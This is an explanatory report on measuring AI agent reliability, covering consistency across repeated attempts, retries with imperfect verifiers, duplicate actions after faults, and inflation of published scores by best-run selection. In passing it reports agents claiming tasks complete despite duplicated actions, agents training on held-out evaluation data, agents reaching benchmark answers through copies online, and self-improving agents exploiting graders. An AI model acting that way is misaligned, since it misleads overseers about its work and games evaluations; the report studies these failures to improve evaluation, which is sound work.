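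The study also has no human score to compare with family pass^4. Four people answered each seed once, without a calculator or other tools, and the team kept only seeds that at least three of them got right. Even on those seeds, people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the pass@1 of most of the leading models among the 18 tested. No one answered a whole family four times, so the results don't show whether people would be more consistent than the models.

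### Has consistency risen with accuracy?

Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure consistency separately from success. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, after excluding 24 with known errors, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps.

Each agent attempts a task five times, and its consistency on that task is (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of attempts that succeed. Five successes or five failures give a score of 1, a four-to-one split gives 0.36, and a three-to-two split gives 0.04. The agent's overall score is the average over tasks. An earlier version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task with mixed results, which the final version corrects.

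An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent by this definition. Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA* page lists one agent that succeeded in 79.2% of attempts and another in 12.9%, both with a consistency of 0.84. With five attempts per task, a score of 0.84 means that about 17% to 25% of tasks had mixed results. The score can show how predictable an agent is, but a buyer also needs to know whether it predictably succeeds.

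Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* combines the results from both benchmarks. The four most accurate agents, which succeeded in 75% to 80% of attempts, have consistency scores of 0.81 to 0.87. Eight agents with accuracy between 44% and 71% score 0.55 to 0.73. The least accurate agent, at 17%, scores 0.80.

This pattern results partly from the formula. An agent with an average success rate of 50% can have a consistency anywhere from 0 to 1, but at 80% the minimum is 0.36. Consistency is therefore likely to rise as accuracy approaches 100%, even if developers do nothing else to improve it.

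Rabanser and colleagues found only small improvements in reliability over two years, but their overall score covers much more than repeated success. It includes how well an agent estimates its own chance of being right and how well it handles faults and reworded instructions. Its consistency component also covers whether the agent follows the same steps and uses similar resources each time, so an agent that books the correct flight through different steps on two runs loses points. Slow growth in this score therefore does not by itself show that pass^k grew slowly.

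The newest models in the Princeton study were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. ThinkingBox-Bench includes later models, and its results suggest that repeated success has begun to improve faster. GPT-5.2 passed 44 tasks in all 20 attempts, GPT-5.4 passed 128, GPT-5.6-sol passed 82 and GPT-6 Astra passed 231. GPT-6 Astra's pass@1 was seven points lower than GPT-5.4's, but it passed almost twice as many tasks in all 20 attempts.

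GPT-6 Astra also failed 147 tasks on all 20 attempts, compared with 45 for GPT-5.4. This may be because the benchmark accepts only one final state for each task, so an agent that always interprets a policy in a way the graders did not intend would fail every attempt. The counts alone cannot separate this from a lack of ability, but they do show that an agent can be more consistent and still have a lower pass@k.

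### Task length as another view of the gap

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the shorter length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2025 METR paper as evidence that reliable completion falls sharply as tasks get longer.

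The gap between the two horizons depends on how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose each doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. The odds are 1 to 1 at the 50% horizon and 4 to 1 at the 80% horizon, so tasks at the 80% horizon are a quarter as long. An agent with a 50% horizon of four hours would then have an 80% horizon of one hour.

Like pass@1, an 80% time horizon averages over different tasks. Time horizons show how much shorter tasks must be for agents to reach a higher average success rate, but measuring consistency requires repeated attempts at each task.

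### How closely the tests resemble real work

All three studies found that AI systems often fail at tasks they have already completed, and that pass@1 does not show how often this happens. They do not support a single figure for the gap between occasional and consistent success. Requiring 20 successes is stricter than requiring four, and requiring success on several versions of a task is stricter still. The gap also varies greatly between models on the same test.

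ThinkingBox-Bench is the closest of the three to ordinary office work. Li and colleagues based its tasks on confidential support cases from real companies, rebuilding the cases with invented firms and records. They do not present the tasks as a representative sample. They left out requests that could reasonably be settled in more than one way, and each of the five invented firms has a database of 72 to 231 rows.

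The simulated customers are also easier to deal with than many real ones. They stay patient, keep to one goal and are meant to remember facts correctly. On 477 of the 507 tasks, the agent passes if the database is right, even if it tells the customer something false about what it did. The easier customers and this grading rule could both make an agent look more dependable than it would be with real customers.

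The Princeton study may also overstate how consistent agents are. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, and they note that agents may be less consistent at the higher settings developers sometimes use to improve accuracy. They tested only one scaffold on each benchmark. They also found that agents using the GAIA scaffold could reach the answers through a stored file or websites hosting copies of the benchmark, and they closed these routes for the final version.

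Success rates also vary by type of task. On ThinkingBox-Bench, Kimi-K3 succeeded in 82% of attempts at retail tasks and 41% at bank support tasks, while GPT-5.4 succeeded in 76% of retail attempts and 65% of bank support attempts. A shop that chose between them by overall score would pick GPT-5.4, even though Kimi-K3 succeeded more often on retail tasks.

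## When do built-in retries make an agent more reliable?

An agent that completes a task only some of the time can become more reliable if it tries several times and delivers only the best attempt. This requires that the agent failed by chance, that there is a way to tell good attempts from bad ones, and that the failed attempts did no damage. Otherwise, retries can raise a published score far more than they help a user, and they sometimes make the agent worse.

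### Who picks the winning attempt?

A verifier is whatever is used to choose which attempt to accept, such as a set of unit tests, a second language model or a person. A score obtained by retrying applies to users only if they have an equally good verifier.

In oracle selection, the tester uses the benchmark's answer key to find a successful attempt. Pass@k relies on this kind of selection. An airline could not select attempts this way, because it would need the agent to work out the correct final state of its database.

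A selection method is deployable if it relies only on information available while the agent works. For example, a system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab writes ten candidate repairs for each software bug, along with its own tests. It keeps the three repairs that pass the most tests, then chooses among them in a further step. A customer could run the whole procedure on a new bug. Formal mathematics is an even better case, since users can run the same proof checker as the tester. If the formal statement captures what they wanted to prove, pass@k is a success rate they can achieve.

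Scores can differ greatly depending on whether attempts are selected with a rule that users could apply themselves. On HumanEval, most of Codex's apparent gain from 100 attempts disappeared when the program had to be chosen with such a rule.

An evaluation can also inflate an agent's score by using the answer key to tell the agent that it has failed and should continue, since most users have nobody to provide that feedback. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers seven difficult benchmarks and reports that repeated submission raised scores on all five in the main suite. Feedback from the answer key helped most where it let the model keep searching.

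### One final answer counts as one attempt

Testers should treat a product that retries internally as a single unit. The agent includes the model, the verifier, the limit on tries and the rule for choosing an answer. The tester gives it a task, lets it retry as it would for a customer, and grades only the answer it delivers. The whole run counts as one attempt, whether the agent tried once or 20 times. If it gives up without an answer, it has not completed the task.

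The average of these grades is the pass@1 of the retrying agent. To measure its pass^k, the tester has to repeat the whole procedure k times for each task. It would be wrong to publish the pass@20 that the agent gets without its verifier, because the product may not always recognize a success when it has one.

### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

Suppose that a verifier accepts every right answer but also accepts a share f of the wrong ones. The agent has a success probability of p and keeps trying until the verifier accepts something. Each try has one of three results:

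- The answer is right and the verifier accepts it, with probability p.
- The answer is wrong and the verifier accepts it, with probability (1 − p)f.
- The answer is wrong and the verifier rejects it, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).

Only a rejection leads to another try, and that try has the same odds as the first. More retries therefore make it more likely that the agent will deliver something, but they cannot change the chance that what it delivers is right. That chance is

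p / (p + (1 − p)f)

With p = 0.2 and f = 0.1, the ceiling is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.08), or 71%. The table shows the agent approaching it while pass@k continues towards 100%.

| Maximum tries | Delivers a right answer | Delivers a wrong answer | Delivers nothing | pass@k with the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 8.0% | 72.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 57.6% | 23.0% | 19.3% | 67.2% |
| 10 | 68.8% | 27.5% | 3.7% | 89.3% |
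| 20 | 71.3% | 28.5% | 0.1% | 98.8% |

The rise from 20% to 71% is a real improvement that customers would notice. But they would also receive a wrong answer 29% of the time instead of 8%, and every wrong answer would have passed the product's own check. The product would have an 18% chance of serving five customers in a row correctly. Someone who mistook pass@20 for the success rate would put that chance at 94%.

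The ceiling depends heavily on how often the agent succeeds without retries. If p is 0.05, the same verifier accepts almost twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so the ceiling is only 34%, although pass@20 is 64%. If p is 0.6, the ceiling is 94%.

Retries can raise an agent's reliability only up to a limit, and raising that limit takes a better verifier. For an agent that answers correctly on 20% of tries to reach 95% reliability, its verifier would have to accept no more than about 1.3% of wrong answers.

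### Evidence from programming tests

This argument comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They tested it on HumanEval and on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, then ran a much larger set of tests to check which of the accepted programs were correct.

Programs that passed the original tests were more likely to be wrong if a weaker model had written them. For many weaker models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than the single-attempt success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o, so even unlimited retries would not have let those models catch up. One faulty program was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. The original tests used only whole numbers, so the program passed.

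These models are old and the problems were short, so the measured rates are weak evidence about current agents. But the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any verifier that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Stroebl and colleagues also found that accepted answers were less likely to be correct as the number of tries grew. The derivation above, in which retries leave that chance unchanged, describes a single task, but a benchmark mixes easy and hard ones. The agent finishes the easy tasks early, so most later tries go to tasks it can hardly do, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong.

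Suppose p, the chance that a try produces a right answer, is 0.6 on half the tasks and zero on the other half, while f, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, is still 0.1. On the impossible half, the verifier accepts a wrong answer for 10% of tasks after one try and for 88% after 20. Over the whole benchmark, raising the limit from one try to 20 increases the share of tasks the agent gets right from 30% to 47%, but reduces the share of accepted answers that are right from 81% to about half. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the best limit is two tries, and by 20 the harm cancels the benefit.

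Stroebl and colleagues ran the same calculation on real programs. When a wrong program did four times as much harm as a right one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they examined. When errors did enough harm, it was better not to use the model at all. When errors did little harm, some models could usefully make many more tries.

An answer accepted only after many rejections therefore deserves extra suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models in mathematics, gives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong as (1 − p)f divided by the share of tries that the verifier accepts. If f is 0.01 and the verifier accepts one try in 20, about 19% of the accepted answers are wrong. If it accepts one in 50, about half are. Human experts rechecked a sample of accepted answers and found that the share of wrong ones rose with the number of tries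 needed. Language models doing the same check underestimated the problem.

Checking answers against an answer key can miss flawed solutions. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the solutions behind correct final answers to competition problems. Some contained serious errors that did not change the answer. Extra sampling did not remove such solutions, and they inflated pass@k the most. These errors matter little to someone who needs only the final answer, but they could mislead a student who wants to learn the method.

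### Verifiers that reject good work

Real verifiers also reject some right answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends the formula to cover this. If the verifier accepts a share t of right answers, the ceiling becomes tp / (tp + (1 − p)f).

A strict verifier can therefore be worth having if the agent can retry. If the verifier accepts 70% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones, the ceiling for an agent with a p of 0.2 rises from 71% to 90%. But if the agent has only one try, its chance of delivering a right answer drops from 20% to 14%.

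Iyengar tested a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The agent repaired 32.5% of the bugs in one attempt, but only 25.1% when a second language model, the verifier, had to approve each repair. The verifier rejected good repairs, and the agent had no second try. Iyengar's method for choosing settings used no verifier with one attempt, a lenient verifier with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

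The value of f depends on the agent as well as the verifier. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval and found that the original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs fail only in unusual cases.

Iyengar measured a different rate from Stroebl and colleagues, although the paper presents its result as a replication of theirs. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept, which rises as models improve, while Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which falls. Both can happen at once because stronger models write fewer wrong programs. Suppose a strong model's programs are correct 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong ones, while a weak model's programs are correct 10% of the time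 and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong ones. About 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. A developer who puts a new model into a retrying product should therefore measure the verifier's error rate again.

### Voting when attempts share the same errors

An agent without a verifier can make several attempts and submit the most common answer. Suppose a task has one right and one wrong answer, and each attempt is right 60% of the time. The majority of five independent attempts is then right 68% of the time. If each attempt is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. As the number of attempts grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% in the first case and zero in the second.

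Voting makes an agent more consistent on each task, but on some tasks it makes the agent consistently wrong. When there are many possible wrong answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, as long as no wrong answer is more common. A benchmark score based on voting therefore levels off at the share of tasks on which the right answer is the most common.

This share can be far below pass@k. Iyengar analyzed published attempts by Llama-3-8B at 128 competition mathematics problems. With enough attempts, the model solved 98% of the problems at least once, but majority voting leveled off near 43%.

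Adding more judges has a similar limit. Iyengar also examined eight language models that judged answers to 500 mathematics problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the share of right answers accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The share of problems solved hardly changed.

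On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less. Using nine verdicts raised the success rate by 4.8 percentage points when the judges chose from 64 attempts. A developer can find out which of these situations applies by running a small trial with known answers.

Adding attempts from a second model helps only if that model succeeds where the first one fails. Llama-3-8B and Google's Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems in the set of 128 mathematics problems. Mixing their attempts would have added about five points if their failures had been independent, but it added only 1.6. Coding agents also share failures. All 175 systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified failed to fix the same 26 of its 500 bugs.

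### Retries that act twice

A coding agent can discard a bad draft and start again, but an agent that issues a refund and then makes a mistake later in the task could pay the customer twice if it retries. A benchmark that restores its database between attempts would show only the successful second attempt, not the duplicate refund. Failed attempts on ThinkingBox-Bench often made unwanted changes to the database, and a product that retries would leave such changes in place unless it could reverse them.

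The same danger exists within one attempt. When a request to a payment service times out, the agent cannot tell whether the service never received the request or carried it out but the reply was lost. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks, such as charging customers and sending emails, in six simulated services. Li deliberately caused faults and recorded every action that took effect.

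After a lost reply, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had gone through before repeating it, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of cases. But they duplicated it in 56% of cases when the first request was still in progress. The agent checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. Li proved that checking alone cannot prevent these duplicates unless there is a known limit on how long a request can take.

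Many programs automatically resend requests that fail. When Li added this feature, the share of runs in which every required action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The agents rarely noticed the duplicated actions, and they reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one. A verifier that relied on the agent's own report would accept most of these runs.

These rates apply to runs with a deliberate fault, not to ordinary work. The agents duplicated nothing in runs without a fault. The effect of a repeated request also depends on how the service is designed. Li's simulated billing service ignored a repeated refund but could charge a customer twice.

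The standard remedy for duplicate actions is an idempotency key, a label that identifies a request. If the service receives the same key twice, it acts only once. In Li's tests, offering keys on every action that needed one cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent their first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

Checking before a retry is still worthwhile where a service does not accept idempotency keys. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) compared an agent that simply retried with one whose software checked for the result of the earlier call before retrying. At three increasing levels of faults, the agent that simply retried duplicated actions in 20%, 44% and 72% of runs, compared with 0%, 16% and 20% for the agent with checking. The checking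 software also attached keys, so checking may explain only part of the difference. The other agent had instructions to retry without checking, so the difference is larger than it would be for an agent that could decide for itself.

Besides duplicating actions, retries can cause new damage. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (2026) describes agents that made new wrong changes or deleted records while recovering from a failure. Idempotency keys do not prevent either. Where possible, a product can avoid much of this harm by letting the agent work on a copy of the data and applying only the attempt that the verifier accepts. Emails and bank transfers can't be tried on a copy, so they have to be checked before they are sent.

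### Failures that more tries do not fix

Retries are most useful when failures come from chance. If the cause persists, the agent is likely to fail again. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) added four hazards to tasks from a benchmark of everyday apps. The hazards are a person with no authority over the task asking the agent to change it, planted instructions, a request to alter an app that the task does not involve, and an error that hides whether an action took effect.

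OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at the original tasks. With all the hazards present, it completed only 44.0% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, even with the answer key used to select the best attempt. For 12 of the 13 models Lia and Dipta tested, the best of four attempts with the hazards was still worse than a single attempt without them. The researchers designed the hazards to cause trouble, so a company may see a drop of a different size.

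### What retries cost

Retries also take time and money. An agent with a p of 0.2 and an f of 0.1 needs 3.6 tries on average before its verifier accepts something, and a customer may have to wait for all of them. If p falls to 0.05, the average rises to 6.9.

A simple retry can match a much more complicated agent. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) ran GPT-4 on HumanEval and retried up to five times whenever a program failed the example tests supplied with the problem. This solved 92.0% of the problems for $2.51. A version that gradually raised the temperature, so that later attempts varied more, solved 93.2% for $2.45.

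None of the elaborate agents that Kapoor and colleagues tested was significantly more accurate than the second version. Two of them, which debugged their programs or reflected on their failures, cost over 50% more. A third, which searched through many possible solutions, cost over 50 times as much. Much of the improvement that developers had credited to planning and reflection could have come from trying again. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing cost alongside accuracy. A fair comparison also gives the simple agent as many retries as the elaborate one.

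Their retry used tests that came with the problem, so a user could have done the same. But the final programs were graded with HumanEval's own tests, and Stroebl and two colleagues later showed that those tests pass some incorrect programs. All three had worked on the earlier paper, and they write that their new results weaken its case that retrying is an effective way to raise accuracy.

### Best-of-n scores in launch announcements

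Developers have published scores that depend on several parallel attempts, a practice called best-of-n. The meaning of such a score for a user depends on the rule for selecting among the attempts and on whether the product uses that rule.

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported two scores on SWE-bench Verified. The first, 77.2%, was an average over ten trials on all 500 problems, with no selection among attempts. It is an estimate of how often one attempt with Anthropic's scaffold and instructions would fix a bug like those in the benchmark.

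The second score, labeled "high compute", was 82.0%. According to the methodology notes, the model made several attempts in parallel. Anthropic discarded repairs that broke the project's visible regression tests, which check that existing features still work. An internal scoring model then picked the best of the remaining repairs, without using the benchmark's hidden grading tests.

Unlike a pass@k score, the 82.0% is therefore achievable in deployment in principle, but only by a customer with a comparable system for generating and choosing repairs. A customer who ran the model once should have expected something closer to 77.2%. The extra 4.8 points removed about a fifth of the failures, but Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, so a reader could not work out how much extra computation the gain required.

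OpenAI's July announcement of a family of models, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes a setting called ultra that runs four agents in parallel by default. The agents coordinate their work instead of each completing the whole task separately, so ultra is not plain best-of-n. The user still receives one final result, so the tester should grade that result once.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Share of failures removed |
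|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.8% | 91.9% | 28% |
| BrowseComp (finding information on the web) | 90.4% | 92.2% | 19% |
| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws) | 71.2% | 74.3% | 11% |

OpenAI sells the ultra setting on some of its subscription plans, so the higher scores describe a product those subscribers can use. For subscribers without access to ultra, the lower scores are the relevant ones. The difference is easy to miss because 92.2% on BrowseComp is attributed to "GPT‑5.6 Sol" in the announcement's text, while the results table lists that score for Sol Ultra and 90.4% for Sol.

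## How much does reporting the best of several runs raise a score?

On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a developer who runs an agent ten times and publishes the highest score typically gains about two percentage points. The gain is larger on benchmarks with fewer tasks. Unlike the gain from a retry built into a product, it doesn't benefit users, who get the same agent whichever run the developer publishes.

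### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason and colleagues at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology measured how much scores vary when the same agent repeats a benchmark. They combined three open models with two scaffolds and tested each of the six agents at two temperatures, zero and the setting recommended for the model. They ran each of these 12 configurations ten times on the 500 bugs of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

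The models were Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding), and Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral. DeepSWE-preview was trained with one of the scaffolds, R2E-Gym. The researchers wrote the other, nano-agent, themselves so that none of the models could have trained with it.

The highest and lowest scores of a single configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Setting the temperature to 0 left the standard deviation unchanged for two of the six agents and raised it for the other four. It also cut the average score of DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

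Results on individual tasks varied far more than the overall scores. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so five attempts would give mixed results on about 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the figures were 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1%.

A run's score varies less than the result on a single task because lucky passes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others. With N tasks and independent attempts, the score's standard deviation is the square root of the average of p(1 − p), divided by the square root of N, where p is the agent's chance of passing each task. If DeepSWE-preview had a 34.4% chance of passing every one of the 500 tasks, the standard deviation would be 2.1 points. The measured value was 1.5 points because the agent almost always passed some tasks and almost always failed others.

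Choosing the best run raises a score much less than choosing the best attempt at each task. DeepSWE-preview's best run out of ten scored 37.0%, far below its pass@5.

### The expected maximum

If run scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), about 84% of runs score no more than one standard deviation above the average. The chance that all of ten runs do so is 0.84¹⁰, or about 18%. A developer who makes ten runs has about an 82% chance of getting at least one score more than a standard deviation above the agent's true average. Repeating this calculation for every possible score gives the expected value of the highest one.

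| Number of runs | Expected best run, in standard deviations above average | Gain if the standard deviation is 0.7 points | 1.5 points | 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |

Most of the increase comes from the first few extra runs. At the median standard deviation, a second run adds 0.8 points, while going from ten runs to twenty adds only 0.5.

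The number of tasks matters more. On a benchmark with 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would be about 3.2 times as large, and reporting the best of ten runs would raise the score by about seven points.

The KTH results come close to these predictions:

| Agent | Average of ten runs | Best run | Gain | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 37.0% | 2.6 | 2.3 |
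| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9% | 37.0% | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9% | 26.4% | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym, temperature 0 | 22.3% | 25.2% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5% | 65.0% | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4% | 32.4% | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The predictions use standard deviations from the same ten runs, so the match mainly confirms that a normal distribution describes the scores fairly well. The fit is worst for DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, whose lowest run was 2.6 points below its average. It was the only one of the 12 configurations to fail a statistical test for a normal distribution.

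A gain of two points can change which agent appears better. With R2E-Gym, Devstral-2 scored half a point higher than DeepSWE-preview on average. If DeepSWE-preview's developers had published its best run beside an average run of Devstral-2, DeepSWE-preview would have appeared to lead by two points.

A developer who reports the best of several runs will usually beat a rival who runs an identical agent once. Suppose the first developer makes ten runs and reports the highest score. Each of the 11 runs is equally likely to score highest, so the first developer wins 10 times out of 11, ignoring ties.

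### What happens when the best run is repeated

If DeepSWE-preview's developers repeated their 37.0% run, they should expect a score of about 34.4%, because the luck that raised their best score would not carry over. An eleventh run would have only a 1 in 11 chance of beating the best of the first ten.

This fall is called the winner's curse, after auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) note in *SOTA or Luck?* that the same effect is well known in genetics and clinical trials. They apply it to public leaderboards, where the top score is the highest of many competing entries.

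*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) measured the winner's curse in agents that improve by trial and error. A model proposes changes to an agent's written instructions, a program tests the new version, and the version with the higher score goes on to the next round. The researchers ran two such methods eight times each on Terminal-Bench tasks. The agents improved by 6.9 to 9.0 points, according to the scores used to choose which versions to keep.

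Zeng and colleagues then retested the surviving versions on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one. The changes now ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. Since the tasks were the same, the earlier gains must have come mostly from lucky attempts.

Picking the best result makes sense when a user keeps the output. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six agents 52 times. They scored each program by how often it ranked a late flight above an on-time one, using a million flights that the agents never saw.

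The median agent's scores on identical attempts had a standard deviation of 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst agents' average scores. Keeping the best of three programs, chosen on a separate set of flights, raised the score on the hidden flights by 0.0081, close to the 0.0091 expected from taking the maximum of three attempts. The gain was real because a finished program can be used again, but it did not reliably predict which agent would do better next time. When the researchers compared two agents using three attempts each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

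The highest score can also come from an attempt that broke the rules. In ten of the 312 attempts, the agent's program either trained on data reserved for evaluation or drew information from the whole batch of flights it was scoring. These ten attempts included the seven highest scores. Removing them lowered the best result from 0.829 to 0.770 but hardly changed the gap between the agents' averages. Anyone who publishes a best run should therefore check what the agent did in that run.

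### Stopping after a good run

A developer can inflate a score by the same amount without planning a batch of ten runs. Suppose a team retests its agent until it scores above its true average. This takes two runs on average, and the published score will be about 1.2 points too high if the standard deviation is 1.5 points. If the team waits for a score at least one standard deviation above average, it will need about six runs, and the score will be about 2.3 points too high, the same as from reporting the best of ten. The team may not mention the earlier runs because it regards them as practice.

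The same bias arises when a team changes something between runs and keeps the change only if the score goes up. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) calculates the size of this bias for a harmful change. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.1. A new prompt that lowers the agent's true average score by 2.1 points will still appear to help about 16% of the time, and the apparent gain in those cases will average about 1.1 points.

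### Attempts dropped as infrastructure errors

Some attempts fail because of the test equipment, such as when a server crashes or the connection to the model drops. Leaving these attempts out raises the score if most of them would have failed anyway, even though excluding them seems fair.

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports tests of one of the company's Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for memory and processors. Under the strictest setting, which shut down any attempt that exceeded the recommended resources, 5.8% of attempts ended in infrastructure errors. Tripling the upper limit cut this to 2.1% but did not measurably change the success rate. Most of the crashed attempts were not on track to reach a correct solution.

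Suppose an agent passes 50% of its attempts and crashes on another 5.8%, all of which it would have failed anyway. Excluding the crashes raises its score to 50/94.2, or 53.1%. This 3.1-point gain is larger than reporting the best of ten runs would produce on SWE-bench Verified, and it requires only one run.

Excluding attempts that time out would have a much larger effect. In tests on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by Buchanan and colleagues, more than half of failed attempts ran out of time. If an agent passes 50% of its attempts and half of its failures are timeouts, excluding the timeouts would raise its score to 67%. The time limit is part of the test, so exceeding it should normally count as a failure.

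The error message alone may not show what was at fault. In *MANGO Arena* (2026), a simulation of companies in a supply chain, 22 of 288 requests to a DeepSeek model returned no usable answer, as did eight requests to OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The simulation treated each failed request as an order for zero goods and recorded a rule violation, which made both models look worse.

GPT-6 Luna's failures came from a limit of 20 requests per minute on the researchers' account, and they disappeared once the test software stayed within it. DeepSeek still had seven failures in the next round. Each time, the model used its entire 12,000-token allowance on hidden reasoning and wrote no answer. Excluding GPT-6 Luna's failures would be reasonable, but excluding DeepSeek's would hide a real fault in the model.

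Testers can avoid judging each case by setting a rule for repeating attempts before they see any results. *InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer infrastructure, repeats an attempt only if the setup fails before the agent starts work. Once the agent starts, the attempt counts, and it scores zero if the agent damages its environment so badly that the grading program cannot run.

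Publishing the number of unscored attempts also helps. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that 2,062 of 2,073 planned attempts in one group of experiments received a score. Only 0.5% were unscored, so no way of counting them could change the result much. When comparing scaffolds, the study counts unscored attempts as failures.

### Trying many scaffolds, prompts or graders

A team that tests 20 versions of an agent and reports only one has selected a result, even if it ran each version once. Part of the gain may be real, since some versions are better than others. In the KTH study, Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, a difference far too large to be luck. Even its pass@5 with R2E-Gym at temperature 0 was only about 60%, below its average with nano-agent.

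Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Most of the gap disappeared when they allowed up to 32 times as long for each task, so the weaker scaffold was mainly slower. In Anthropic's tests, removing all limits on memory and processors was alone enough to raise the score by six points over the strictest setting.

A developer may fairly publish the score of the best scaffold if it names the scaffold and users can run it. Comparing that score with a rival model's score is unfair if the developer tried many scaffolds for its own model and only one for the rival's.

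When the versions differ only slightly, most of the apparent gain can be luck. Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 sets of advice for an agent, then made 16 attempts with each set at each of ten Terminal-Bench tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%. Choosing the best-scoring advice for each task raised the estimate to 61.8%. They calculated that the same selection would have produced an estimate only about three points lower if all 100 sets had been equally good, so roughly nine of the 12.6 points gained were luck.

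Selection inflates scores more on short tests. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored best on a fixed set of questions. They then measured the final versions on 600 other questions. The selection scores were 13 to 20 points too high when the models selected on 16 questions, and one to five points too high when they selected on 256. These were single-turn tasks, such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems, so the figures may not apply to agents.

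Repeating the winning version on the same questions would expose lucky attempts, but only new questions can reveal whether the version also happens to suit the original ones. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the winning version's score from the performance a team should expect if it repeated the whole search and used the resulting version on new tasks. A buyer needs to know the expected performance.

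The choice of grader can matter more than either kind of luck. Zeng and colleagues examined some of the largest gains reported for self-improving agents on 12 benchmarks. Adding one sentence to the original instructions typically reproduced 90% of the gain. That sentence usually told the agent to use the only answer format the grader accepted, or exploited an unofficial version of the benchmark. After the researchers repaired the grading, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A team that tried several graders and reported the highest score could raise its result far more than by rerunning its agent.

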